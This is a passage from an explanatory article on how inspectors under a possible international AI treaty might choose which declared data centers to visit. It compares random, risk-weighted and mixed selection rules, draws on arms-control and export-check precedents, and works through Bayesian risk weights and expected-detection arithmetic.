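# Risk-weighted and random selection of AI facilities for inspection

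## How declared AI facilities would be chosen for inspection

The most capable AI systems depend on thousands of specialized chips housed in data centers. Because the chips are expensive and few companies make them, several groups of researchers have proposed that an international agreement on AI be based on tracking them. States that joined would report their AI data centers, and inspectors would visit some of these each year to check that nobody was using them for a forbidden purpose, such as training a system larger than the agreement allows. As of late 2026, there is no such agreement and no international inspectorate for AI, but there is experience from other kinds of inspection.

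A *declared site* is an AI data center or other chip-holding facility, such as a warehouse, that a state has reported under an agreement and that inspectors may visit. The *inspectorate* is the body that chooses sites and sends the inspectors. It could be an international agency or the other party to the agreement, and arms control has examples of both. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written for a research sprint in April 2026. In bilateral treaties the states inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47 percent of cases.

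*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each state keeps a registry of its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors at a declared site would start by checking that a random sample of the chips registered there is present, since a missing chip may be in use elsewhere. They would also look for chips that should not be there and for tampering, both with the chips and with any cameras or seals left from earlier visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists some places where extra chips could be hidden: in plain sight in declared server rooms, in areas that supposedly hold no chips, and in secret rooms.

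It is harder for inspectors to check how chips are used than whether they are present, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that chips keep activity logs, which inspectors would compare with the declared purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how such checks might run without exposing a company's models and data. They expect that a determined state could get around the hardware-based versions until much more research is done.

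*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. There could also be many sites to inspect. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and thousands to tens of thousands above 1 megawatt, which is enough to power roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Only a fraction of these data centers hold AI chips. But developers can increasingly split one training run across several locations, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch fairly small centers too.

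For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear facilities for decades, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That averages a little over two per facility. A new AI inspectorate would probably manage fewer at first, and it would have trouble hiring because arms control inspectors earn \$80,000 to \$130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn \$500,000 to \$3 million, according to the same source.

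Cameras and guarded perimeters would remove some of the need for frequent visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest them in case routine visits are too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used between inspections. Someone would still have to check that the cameras work and that nobody has tampered with them, so the inspectorate would still have more sites than it could visit and would need a rule for choosing among them.

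### Five sites and one visit

Suppose a state has declared five sites, A to E, and the inspectorate can make one visit a year. The *selection probability* of a site is the chance that inspectors visit it in a given round. The five probabilities must add up to the number of visits per round, so they total 1 (100 percent) with one visit and 2 with two.

Under *uniform random selection* every declared site has the same selection probability, here 20 percent. The inspectorate could draw a letter from a hat.

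Now suppose that an intelligence tip points to site A, making it a *flagged site*, meaning one identified by at least one risk signal. The inspectorate judges A six times as likely as an ordinary site to be in violation, so it gives A a *risk weight* of 6 and leaves the others at 1. *Targeting* means giving sites with higher risk weights higher selection probabilities. The simplest way is to make the probabilities proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 10, so A has a 60 percent chance of selection and each of the others has a 10 percent chance. Under a blunter rule, inspectors always go to the site with the highest weight, so A's chance is 100 percent and the others' is zero.

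A *random floor* is a minimum selection probability that the inspectorate guarantees to every declared site, whatever its risk weight. With a floor of 15 percent, sites B to E each have a 15 percent chance of selection, and site A has the remaining 40 percent. A rule that combines targeting with a random floor is a *mixed design*.

| Site | Risk weight | Uniform random selection | Targeting in proportion | Always the highest weight | Mixed design, 15% floor |
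|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20% | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| C | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| D | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 15% |

If the tip is right, choosing a site in proportion to its weight works better than giving every site an equal chance, because it raises the probability of inspecting the guilty site from 20 percent to 60. But a government planning a violation can choose where to commit it. If it can guess what attracts inspectors, it will put the forbidden training run at site C, where the chance of a visit has just fallen from 20 percent to 10. If inspectors always chose the site with the highest weight, they would never visit C as long as A ranked first.

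A state planning to cheat does not need to see the risk weights to work out which sites the inspectorate neglects. It knows which of its data centers have military tenants and which ones inspectors have visited in past years, so a few rounds of heavily targeted inspections may give it enough information.

Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about verification as a whole. A violator who wants to avoid being caught will target the part of the system with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They add that cost may push a violator toward a riskier route, and that small violations in several places can add up. Their argument concerns kinds of checking, but it applies fairly well to sites. The point about cost applies too, since site C is a good hiding place only if it has enough chips to be worth using.

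The random floor is meant to limit the damage. In the example, it raises C's chance of inspection from 10 percent to 15 and lowers A's from 60 percent to 40. Some facility's chance has to fall when another's rises, because the inspectorate has only one visit to allocate.

### Sites missing from the list

A state can also cheat by not declaring a data center. An undeclared data center has a zero probability of selection in every column of the table, and changing the weights or floors cannot raise that probability.

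Baker and colleagues distinguish between verifying that the use of known data centers is accounted for and verifying that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The second task uses different tools: intelligence work, whistleblowers, satellite images, and purchase records for power and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret buildings will succeed often enough for a verification system to rely on it. They would track chips from the factory onward, because chips are made in only a few places and, once finished, are easy to hide among other computers.

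Inspecting declared sites can also help find secret ones. If the chips in a secret data center came from a declared one, an inspector who counts chips at the declared site may notice that some are missing. An inspector can also find undeclared chips in a back room of a declared site. But inspections drawn by lottery from the list of declared sites won't detect chips that a state buys outside the registry and installs at an unlisted address. By the weakest-part argument, there is also little point in raising the chance of detection at declared sites far above the chance of finding a hidden one, because a careful cheater would then build in secret (unless that is much slower or more expensive, which it may well be).

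### What the proposals say about choosing sites

The AI verification literature covers what inspectors should do inside a data center in much more detail than which data centers they should inspect.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors open a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures, check a random sample of monitoring devices and trace the whereabouts of randomly chosen chips. Their main text has no corresponding rule for choosing among declared sites. Scher and Thiergart also describe sampling chips during physical inspections, but they do not specify which data centers inspectors would visit first or most often. This may be because chips are easier to sample. One H100 is much like another, so random selection is the obvious method. Data centers differ in size, owner and purpose, and an inspectorate that ignored those differences would lose useful information.

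The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids having to choose among declared facilities by monitoring them all. It would ban any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about \$500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in those facilities. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval for training runs above a set size. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a named site requested by a state that suspects a violation.

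If inspectors are always present, nobody has to decide where to send them. This requires a permanent staff at every facility above a very low threshold, which is one reason the draft also calls for states to consolidate their chips. The draft expresses hope that tamper-resistant controls built into the chips will later allow fewer inspections, at which point the inspectorate would have to start choosing which facilities to inspect. It also acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

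Andersson Sundén and colleagues come closest to proposing a rule for selecting facilities. They propose a monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use. As a second layer, inspectors would make routine visits to "top-tier facilities" and would also carry out on-site inspections when the data showed an anomaly or a state requested one. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful patron.

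This scheme does not select any sites at random. If, among the five sites, E is top-tier and A has shown an anomaly, inspectors visit A and E, and B, C and D have no chance of selection until something looks wrong there. A cheater therefore has an incentive to use a mid-sized center and keep its data looking ordinary. Under the proposal, the monitoring network is supposed to make that hard to do while running a forbidden project, but how well it would work depends on the sensors. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power consumption when a capable state is trying to disguise it. If they are right, some visits to unremarkable sites would be worth making as a check on the monitoring itself.

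*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a recent proposal from a neighboring field, recommends a mixture of random and risk-based selection. Its auditors would check whether people still understand research that AI systems have produced. They could choose pieces of work by importance, by signs that no human reviewed them, at random, or by a combination of these. The paper advises keeping a random portion so that auditors can follow trends, and adds that risk cues become important for early detection when failures are rare. These audits cover research contributions rather than treaty compliance, and the auditors don't face an adversary who moves prohibited work to the least-watched site. The argument about trends still applies to data centers.

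### How American officials pick chip holders to visit

The closest existing practice to inspecting foreign AI data centers is the American end-use check. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, sends officers abroad to check whether buyers have the controlled goods they ordered, including advanced AI chips, and are using them as promised. In 2024, the bureau set out how overseas data centers could qualify for a general authorization to receive these chips, and one consideration was whether the applicant agreed to on-site checks by US officials (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

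The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes in some detail how the bureau chooses its checks. The audit covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and is not specifically about AI chips. The process it describes is targeted at every stage. An annual strategy sets priorities, including emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. Specialists then search shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky transactions. Other offices give them the names of companies for intelligence-related checks, without a written procedure.

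In practice, the targeting was unsystematic. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not say they used the bureau's main guidance on priorities, and one was not familiar with it. One specialist searched transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment, and they did not record the analysis behind their choices. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had found similar inconsistency in 2020.

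Officers carried out 676 of these checks over the two years. They rated 544 favorable and 38 unfavorable, and could not complete the verification in the other 94. About 6 percent of the checks were unfavorable, but the specialists had picked these shipments because they looked suspicious, and the bureau checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year, so the results can't be used to estimate how much diversion there was among the rest. If the bureau had chosen even a small share of its checks at random, it could have compared the targeted checks with them.

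The analogy with an AI agreement is limited because the bureau selects transactions rather than sites, has no complete list of declared facilities to draw from, and acts for one government under that government's own export law. Its risk judgments can also be very coarse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a licensing rule issued in November, singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of chip diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States from that license requirement if they meet reporting conditions. A risk judgment about a whole country would not help an inspector choose between two data centers in Malaysia.

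The inspector general recommended that the bureau define how it selects targets and use risk assessments to help choose them, and the bureau agreed. Before its first visit, an AI inspectorate would likewise need a written method for turning a tip or an unusual power reading into a risk score.

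## Turning tips, military links, power use and past discrepancies into risk weights

A signal should raise a site's risk weight only if it turns up more often at violating sites than at compliant ones. If power use jumps at every data center in a hot summer, a jump in July is almost no evidence of a violation. Since there has never been an AI agreement to violate, nobody can look up how often violators show a given signal. The inspectorate would have to borrow evidence from other fields and consider what else could cause each signal.

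### Tips

A tip is a claim by a person or a government that something forbidden is happening at a particular site. Baker and colleagues discuss whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies as sources, and rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie convincingly. But Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective. Both views are compatible with tips working well against large projects and badly against small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

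United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 to look for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Foreign intelligence agencies gave them about 100 tips, and they had time to follow up about 30.

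Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, said in an article published by the IAEA that they found something at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence. The finds were a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. Frontline's November 2003 interview, *Hans Blix*, lists the third find as a dump of conventional ammunition instead. The inspectors had found the warheads without a tip, at a site Iraq had declared. None of the tips led to a weapon of mass destruction, and Blix recalled the inspectors' reaction: "If these tips are the best -- what is the rest?"

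So about one tip in ten led to a find, and none led to what the inspectors were looking for. British officials later counted four successes in ten visits based on British tips, but these were finds of documents and illegal imports. An AI inspectorate should decide in advance what counts as a hit. Otherwise it could record a tip about a secret training run as correct when inspectors had found only an unregistered server.

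Iraq had no stocks of these weapons in March 2003, so no tip about them could have been right. We therefore can't use the Iraqi record to estimate how often tips are correct when there is a real violation. The record is still evidence that well-funded intelligence agencies can supply around 100 tips about a state that doesn't have the suspected weapons.

Blix had some explanations for this. Defectors may claim to know more than they do in order to get asylum. Intelligence agencies expect blame if they miss a threat but not if they raise a false alarm, and they had missed Iraqi weapons programs before 1991. *The Importance of Inspections* (Blix, 2004) adds that the occupying powers offered rewards after the invasion for tips leading to weapons stores, but received no such tips. Defectors had supplied plenty of leads before the invasion. Perhaps people guess less freely when soldiers can quickly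 check what they say.

Tips about AI would have similar problems. A company might report a competitor, or a government might invent a tip to get its inspectors near another country's models. A state that was cheating could plant tips about its own innocent sites to keep the inspectors busy. A tip about a training run could also go stale quickly. Baker and colleagues are concerned with violations that use thousands of chips for several months, so a year-old tip may describe a run that finished long ago. A tip about a hidden room full of chips would stay useful as long as the chips stayed there.

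### Military links

The armed forces might own a data center, rent space in it or have a base next door. Such a link suggests that a violation would be easier to carry out there, because guards already keep outsiders away and the staff are used to keeping secrets. A government that wanted a forbidden AI system might also want it for military purposes. Unlike a tip, though, a military link isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Armies also use computers for payroll, maintenance and weather forecasts, so the link has many innocent explanations.

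The inspectorate could learn about these links from the state's declaration, company records or intelligence. Ownership usually changes slowly, so the information stays accurate for years. Tenants are harder to identify. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it tracks large data centers, notes that rental arrangements between AI companies and data center owners are often secret. A defense ministry could hide its presence by renting through a contractor.

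Military secrecy also makes it harder to interpret a refusal to let inspectors in. Iraq often turned away an earlier team of inspectors in the 1990s, and many governments took this as a sign that it was hiding banned weapons. Blix told Frontline that Iraq may have been protecting its conventional weapons. American and British aircraft were patrolling overhead, and Iraqi officials may have feared that inspectors would tell them where to find ammunition dumps to bomb the next day. Blix also thought wounded pride might have been a reason. A refusal at a military data center should still count as a warning sign, but it has more innocent explanations than a refusal at a commercial one.

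An agreement could avoid some of this by keeping AI chips away from secret sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would confine clusters of more than 16 H100s to monitored facilities, where states would aim not to house AI chips alongside other kinds of computers. An army could therefore keep such a cluster on a base only if it let inspectors into that part of the base. This comes close to barring AI chips from secret military sites, and a treaty could ban them there outright.

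Inspectors would still need to know where the remaining military-linked sites are. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as a precedent. It included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for each side's declared weapons. A state can thus give an inspectorate sensitive locations without publishing them.

### Power use

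Power data can reveal how much electricity a site could use and how much it is using now. An unexpectedly high capacity may mean that the site has undeclared chips. An unexpectedly high load may mean that chips are running when the operator says they are idle. But both figures may look normal if a company trains a forbidden model on declared chips that it says are serving customers. Scher and Thiergart expect this case to be hard to detect with outside measurements.

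Outsiders can estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It multiplies the number of units by the capacity of each to get the site's total cooling capacity. Some of the heat comes from lights and power supplies, so Epoch AI divides the total by an overhead factor to estimate the power available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

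Estimates of a site's power use are imprecise. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its figures for the power drawn by a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling estimates could be off by up to a factor of two, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. A site that declares 100 megawatts and appears from above to use 130 is therefore unremarkable. Converting the computers' power to the site's total adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI normally multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, so a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts could draw 120 or 140 in total.

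Analysts can make larger mistakes when they misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside for analysts to count. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. Inspectors already have the address of a declared site, but that won't help them estimate its capacity if the cooling equipment is inside an ordinary office building.

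It is somewhat easier to tell whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats colored motion streaks on the cooling fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. Thermal images can also show that machines are running, but not what they are computing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, published by *Space.com*, includes a thermal image of a 700-megawatt cryptocurrency mine that is detailed enough to show where heat was escaping.

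People can also read too much into images of buildings. In 2002, President Bush cited satellite pictures as evidence that Iraq was expanding former nuclear installations. Iraq then invited journalists inside, and they found no centrifuges.

A mismatch between a declaration and an image may mean only that construction is late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with public claims about data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found inconsistencies, and concluded that analysts should not rely only on official timelines, permits or company publications. Hot weather and new customers can also raise power use without any violation.

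Meters would be more precise, but they are useful only if their readings can be trusted. A state-owned utility could alter its figures. Some data centers generate electricity with on-site gas turbines, which the grid's meters don't measure. An operator could also run pointless calculations to keep its load steady, so that a forbidden run would not stand out. Baker and colleagues suggest putting sensors that both sides have checked inside the data center, though someone would first have to manufacture and install them. A single meter reading is weak evidence of what a facility will be doing when inspectors arrive, so a record covering several months would be more useful. An estimate of capacity stays valid until the operator adds or removes equipment.

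### Past discrepancies

When inspectors check a site's chips against the registry, they will probably find some discrepancies. Some may be clerical errors, such as a mistyped serial number or a failure to record that a chip went back to the manufacturer for repair. These are little evidence of cheating. A chip that is missing without explanation is more serious, because the operator may have moved it to a secret site.

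The inspectorate could tell the two apart by giving the operator a short deadline to produce each missing chip or document what happened to it. It could also look for patterns, since typing errors should make the registry's count too high about as often as too low, while theft or diversion should always leave chips missing. Under the draft treaty, states would give at least 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, so inspectors could check an operator's explanation against earlier notices.

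Even so, a missing chip does not prove that a secret data center exists. Iraq could not account for all the biological and chemical material it had once possessed, but Blix warned the Security Council against concluding that Iraq still had it. An Iraqi official told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed the material in 1991, and regretted that no inspectors had been present. Blix came to think this account was not unlikely. The draft treaty would prevent a similar dispute over AI chips by forbidding states to destroy them without oversight.

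Small shortages can matter. If 20 H100s are missing from a site with 10,000, the shortage is only 0.2 percent of the total but more than the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Inspectors who check a random 100 of the 10,000 chips have only an 18 percent chance of selecting any of the missing 20. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone missing, especially if it comes from a single visit.

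The inspectorate would record past discrepancies itself, so dishonest informants would not be a problem, but the record would have a different bias. Inspectors find more errors at sites they visit more often. If every error raises a site's risk weight, the site will get more visits, inspectors will find more errors there, and its weight will rise again. Counting discrepancies per visit, or per chip checked, would avoid this. An operator can also lower the count by borrowing chips from another site for the day of the inspection.

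Unexplained losses should also raise a site's risk weight for longer than clerical errors do. Once an operator has corrected a serial number, there is little reason to keep the site's weight raised. A missing chip remains a concern until somebody finds it or it becomes too old to be useful. The chip is probably no longer at the site that lost it, though, so the inspectorate may need to raise the weights of the operator's other sites as well.

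### Closer inspection as a penalty

Another reason to give sites with a bad record a higher weight is that operators may behave better to avoid it. The economist Winston Harrington made this argument in 1988 to explain why American firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one much more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into that group and can leave after passing an inspection. As Gray and Shadbegian (2005) explain, enforcement is costly for firms, so they want to stay out of the heavily inspected group, which makes being moved there a penalty in addition to any fine.

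Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, sets out the mathematics. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances of inspection in the lightly and heavily inspected groups, $F$ the fine, and $c$ the cost of complying for one round. Let $\beta$ be the weight that a firm gives to next round's costs compared with this round's. If a violator moves to the heavily inspected group whenever inspectors catch it, and gets out only by passing an inspection, it will comply while it is in that group as long as

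$$c \le p_2F + \frac{\beta p_2\,(p_2F - p_1F)}{1-\beta(1-p_1)}$$

The first term on the right is the expected fine, and the second is the benefit of returning to the lightly inspected group. Suppose the fine is 10, the chance of inspection is 10 percent in the lightly inspected group and 50 percent in the heavily inspected group, and $\beta$ is 0.9 (all invented numbers). The expected fine in the heavily inspected group is 5, but a firm there will comply at any cost up to about 14.5.

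In the model, the scheme does less to deter firms that inspectors have not caught yet. If complying costs 8, a firm in the lightly inspected group will cheat, because its expected fine is only 1. Friesen shows that having two groups saves inspections only when the regulator accepts partial compliance. A regulator that wants every firm to comply all the time must inspect the lightly inspected group as often as it would without the scheme. This is a serious problem for an AI agreement meant to prevent even one forbidden training run.

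The model may fit AI better in one respect, because a visit to a data center could interrupt work and put trade secrets at risk, which would give even a compliant operator a reason to avoid frequent visits. In Friesen's version, a firm loses nothing from an inspection that it passes. But the model also treats each firm separately, which fits AI less well, since a state has many data centers and could accept heavy inspection at one while cheating at another. A penalty that applied to the operator or the state, rather than to a single data center, would be harder to avoid.

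Friesen also finds a cheaper version, in which the regulator moves firms into the heavily inspected group at random and never inspects firms outside it. This version works only if complying is cheap enough compared with the fine and the regulator's target is not too high. It also assumes that every firm in the uninspected group cheats, which an AI agreement could hardly accept.

The evidence for Harrington's explanation is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested it in a laboratory by moving participants between two inspection groups. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory Dealing* explains the high compliance of American firms differently, suggesting that the regulator tolerates some violations to encourage compliance elsewhere. It seems reasonable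 to expect heavier inspection to deter violations somewhat, but an inspectorate shouldn't use Harrington's model to calculate how much. It should also lower a site's weight after clean inspections, since in the model the incentive to comply comes from the chance of leaving the more heavily inspected group.

### From signals to weights

In this invented example, one of 100 declared sites is in violation, but the inspectorate doesn't know which. Its test for unusual power use finds an anomaly at 60 percent of violating sites and 5 percent of compliant ones.

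On average, the test will flag 0.6 violating sites and 4.95 of the 99 compliant ones. The chance that a flagged site is in violation is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 4.95), or about 11 percent. This calculation applies *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Although the anomaly is 12 times as common at violating sites, most flagged sites are compliant because there are so many more compliant sites.

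Odds make it easier to add further evidence. The odds of violation at an ordinary site start at 1 to 99. The anomaly multiplies them by 12 (60 percent divided by 5 percent), giving 12 to 99. If a tip about the same site then arrives from an independent source, and tips are three times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one, the odds become 36 to 99. The chance of violation is then 36 / 135, or about 27 percent.

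But suppose the informant works for the power company and was reacting to the same readings. The tip is then just as likely at a flagged site that is innocent as at one that is guilty, so it adds no information and the chance is still 11 percent. If the inspectorate multiplied by three anyway, it would count the same evidence twice. It could easily make this mistake if an intelligence agency passed on the tip without saying where it came from, perhaps to protect its source. The same double counting happens when two agencies separately report one defector's story. If the informant saw the power data but also knew something else, the right multiplier is between one and three.

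For the risk weights, an ordinary site is one where the test found no anomaly. That result lowers the site's chance of being in violation from the 1 percent average to 0.4 percent.

| Evidence at the site | Chance of violation | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 0.4% | 1 |
| Power anomaly | 11% | 26 |
| Anomaly and independent tip | 27% | 63 |
| Anomaly and tip based on the same power data | 11% | 26 |

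The weights depend little on how common cheating is. If only one site in 1,000 were in violation, the probability of a violation at a flagged site would fall from 11 percent to 1.2 percent, but it would still be about 28 times the probability at an unflagged site. Governments that disagree about how much cheating goes on could therefore still agree on where to inspect.

They do need to agree on how good the test is. If it flagged 10 percent of compliant sites instead of 5, a flagged site would have only a 6 percent chance of being in violation. Epoch AI's error margins help show how realistic the invented numbers are. Suppose the inspectorate compares declared capacity with a satellite estimate, 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. To flag only 5 percent of compliant sites, it would have to limit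 flags to sites whose estimated capacity was at least about 1.54 times the declared figure. It would then catch 60 percent of violators only if their true capacity were about 1.65 times the declared figure. If their true capacity were 1.3 times the declared figure, it would catch about 26 percent. The example's 60 percent detection rate is therefore realistic for large violations but too optimistic for small ones.

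Inspectors can measure false alarms by visiting both flagged sites and randomly chosen ones. Measuring how often a test catches real violators is harder when nobody has identified any. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and exercises in which a team tries to defeat the verification system. If companies staged violations at a few cooperating data centers, the inspectorate could at least count how many its tests detected. There may be no good way to estimate the multiplier for military links, so it would rest almost entirely on judgment, and a low number would be safer. Chemical weapons inspectors also rank plants by a numerical score, but the quality of any such score depends on the judgments used to set it.

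### Signals that move with the violation

If a state moves a forbidden project from site A to site C, some signals will move with it because the violation causes them. Unexplained power use will appear at C, and missing or undeclared chips may too. But if the army owns A, it will still own A after the move, and C's ownership will look no more suspicious than before.

A cheater can therefore avoid the effect of a fixed attribute by choosing a different site. Avoiding a signal that the violation causes requires disguising the violation, which may cost money or slow the project.

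| Signal | Does the violation cause it? | Can a cheater see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | Yes, if the informant saw the violation | Usually not |
| Military link | No | Yes |
| Unexplained power use | Often | Partly |
| Past discrepancy | Sometimes, but it then stays on the site's record | Yes |

How to classify the less obvious entries depends on where the information came from. If an informant reports a site only because it belongs to the army, the tip just restates a fixed attribute, which the inspectorate may already have counted. Missing chips are initially a sign of a violation, but once inspectors record them, the record stays with that site even if the state commits its next violation elsewhere.

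A cheater will know which sites have military tenants, and it will usually know what inspectors found on earlier visits because the inspectors will have asked about it. It can also read its own power meters and buy the same commercial satellite images as everybody else. It may not know how large an anomaly has to be before the inspectorate reacts. It is least likely to know about tips, although a sudden visit to a previously neglected data center might make it suspect an informant.

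## How much targeting raises expected detection

Once it has risk weights, an inspectorate can calculate how much targeting would improve its chance of catching a violation. Suppose that exactly one declared site is in violation, that the violation has already begun, and that it stays where it is. (A cheater who moves it to avoid inspectors will do better than the figures below suggest.)

*Expected detection* is the chance of catching the violation in one round of inspections, averaged over the sites where the inspectorate believes it may be:

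$$D=\sum_i p_i\,q_i\,d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that the violation is at site $i$, $q_i$ is the site's selection probability, and $d_i$ is the chance that a visit there would find it. To get $p_i$, the inspectorate divides the site's risk weight by the sum of all the weights. In the earlier five-site example, A has a weight of 6 out of 10, so $p_i$ is 60 percent for A and 10 percent for each of the others. If a visit to the violating site always finds the violation, targeting in proportion to the weights gives an expected detection of 0.6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 40 percent. Uniform random selection gives 20 percent, and always visiting A gives 60 percent.

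Always visiting A gives the highest expected detection because each percentage point of selection probability adds six times as much at A as at B. Moving probability from B to A therefore keeps raising expected detection until A reaches 100 percent. The same reasoning applies to each additional visit, so expected detection is highest when inspectors visit the sites with the highest weights and choose none at random. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, calls the equivalent rule for screening passengers well known.

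If some visits are more likely to succeed than others, inspectors should rank sites by $p_i d_i$ instead. They may also need to allow for the length of a visit. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) covers the theory of looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes. To find it as quickly as possible on average, the searcher should always open the box with the highest chance of success per hour. By that rule, inspectors should visit a small data center before a huge one that is nine times as likely to hold the violation but takes ten times as long to inspect.

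### A hundred sites and ten inspections

Now suppose there are 100 declared sites and ten inspections per round, and that inspectors always find the violation if they visit the site where it is. The inspectorate has flagged ten sites and believes there is a 50 percent chance that the violation is at one of them. Each flagged site then has a 5 percent chance of holding the violation, nine times the 0.56 percent chance for each of the other 90. A test that caught half of all violators and wrongly flagged about a tenth of compliant sites would produce flags roughly this accurate. That test is worse than the one for unusual power use in the earlier example.

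| Selection rule | Each flagged site's selection probability | Each other site's selection probability | Expected detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Square-root weights | 25% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Proportional weights | 50% | 5.6% | 27.8% |
| Flagged sites only | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Under proportional weights, a flagged site is nine times as likely to get an inspection as an unflagged one. The ten flagged sites together have as much weight as the other 90, so each group gets five inspections on average. Under square-root weights, a flagged site is only three times as likely to get an inspection, since three is the square root of nine, and the flagged group gets 2.5 inspections on average.

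Visiting only flagged sites catches the violation five times as often as uniform selection, which would need 50 inspections instead of ten to match it. But once inspectors have visited all ten flagged sites, an eleventh inspection would raise expected detection by only 0.56 percentage points, and doubling the number of inspections to 20 would raise it from 50 percent to about 56.

If the inspectorate had flagged 20 sites, with the same 50 percent split equally among them, it could visit only ten. Expected detection would be 25 percent whichever ten it visited, so it could choose them by lot without reducing that figure. An inspectorate that doesn't overstate the precision of its weights will often give several sites the same weight.

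Meng gives an example with three levels of suspicion, in which airport staff can check 220 of 880 passengers and one passenger is a terrorist. Uniform selection catches the terrorist 25 percent of the time, square-root weights 66 percent, and checking the most suspicious passengers first 85 percent. The gap between the last two is smaller in relative terms than in the example of 100 sites, partly because airport staff can check a quarter of the passengers, while inspectors in that example can check only a tenth of the sites.

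Inspectors can miss a violation during a visit, as in the earlier case of the 20 missing chips. Suppose each visit has a 50 percent chance of finding a violation if there is one. Visiting only flagged sites then gives an expected detection of 25 percent in the first round, and a site that passes may still have a violation. Each clean visit halves a site's weight relative to a site that nobody has visited. A flagged site's weight falls from 9 to 4.5, then to 2.25 and 1.125, so inspectors should visit each flagged site four times before they visit any other site once.

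That calculation assumes each visit has the same, independent chance of success. But inspectors who missed a false wall once may well miss it again, so they should turn to other sites sooner or bring different equipment.

### When the weights are wrong

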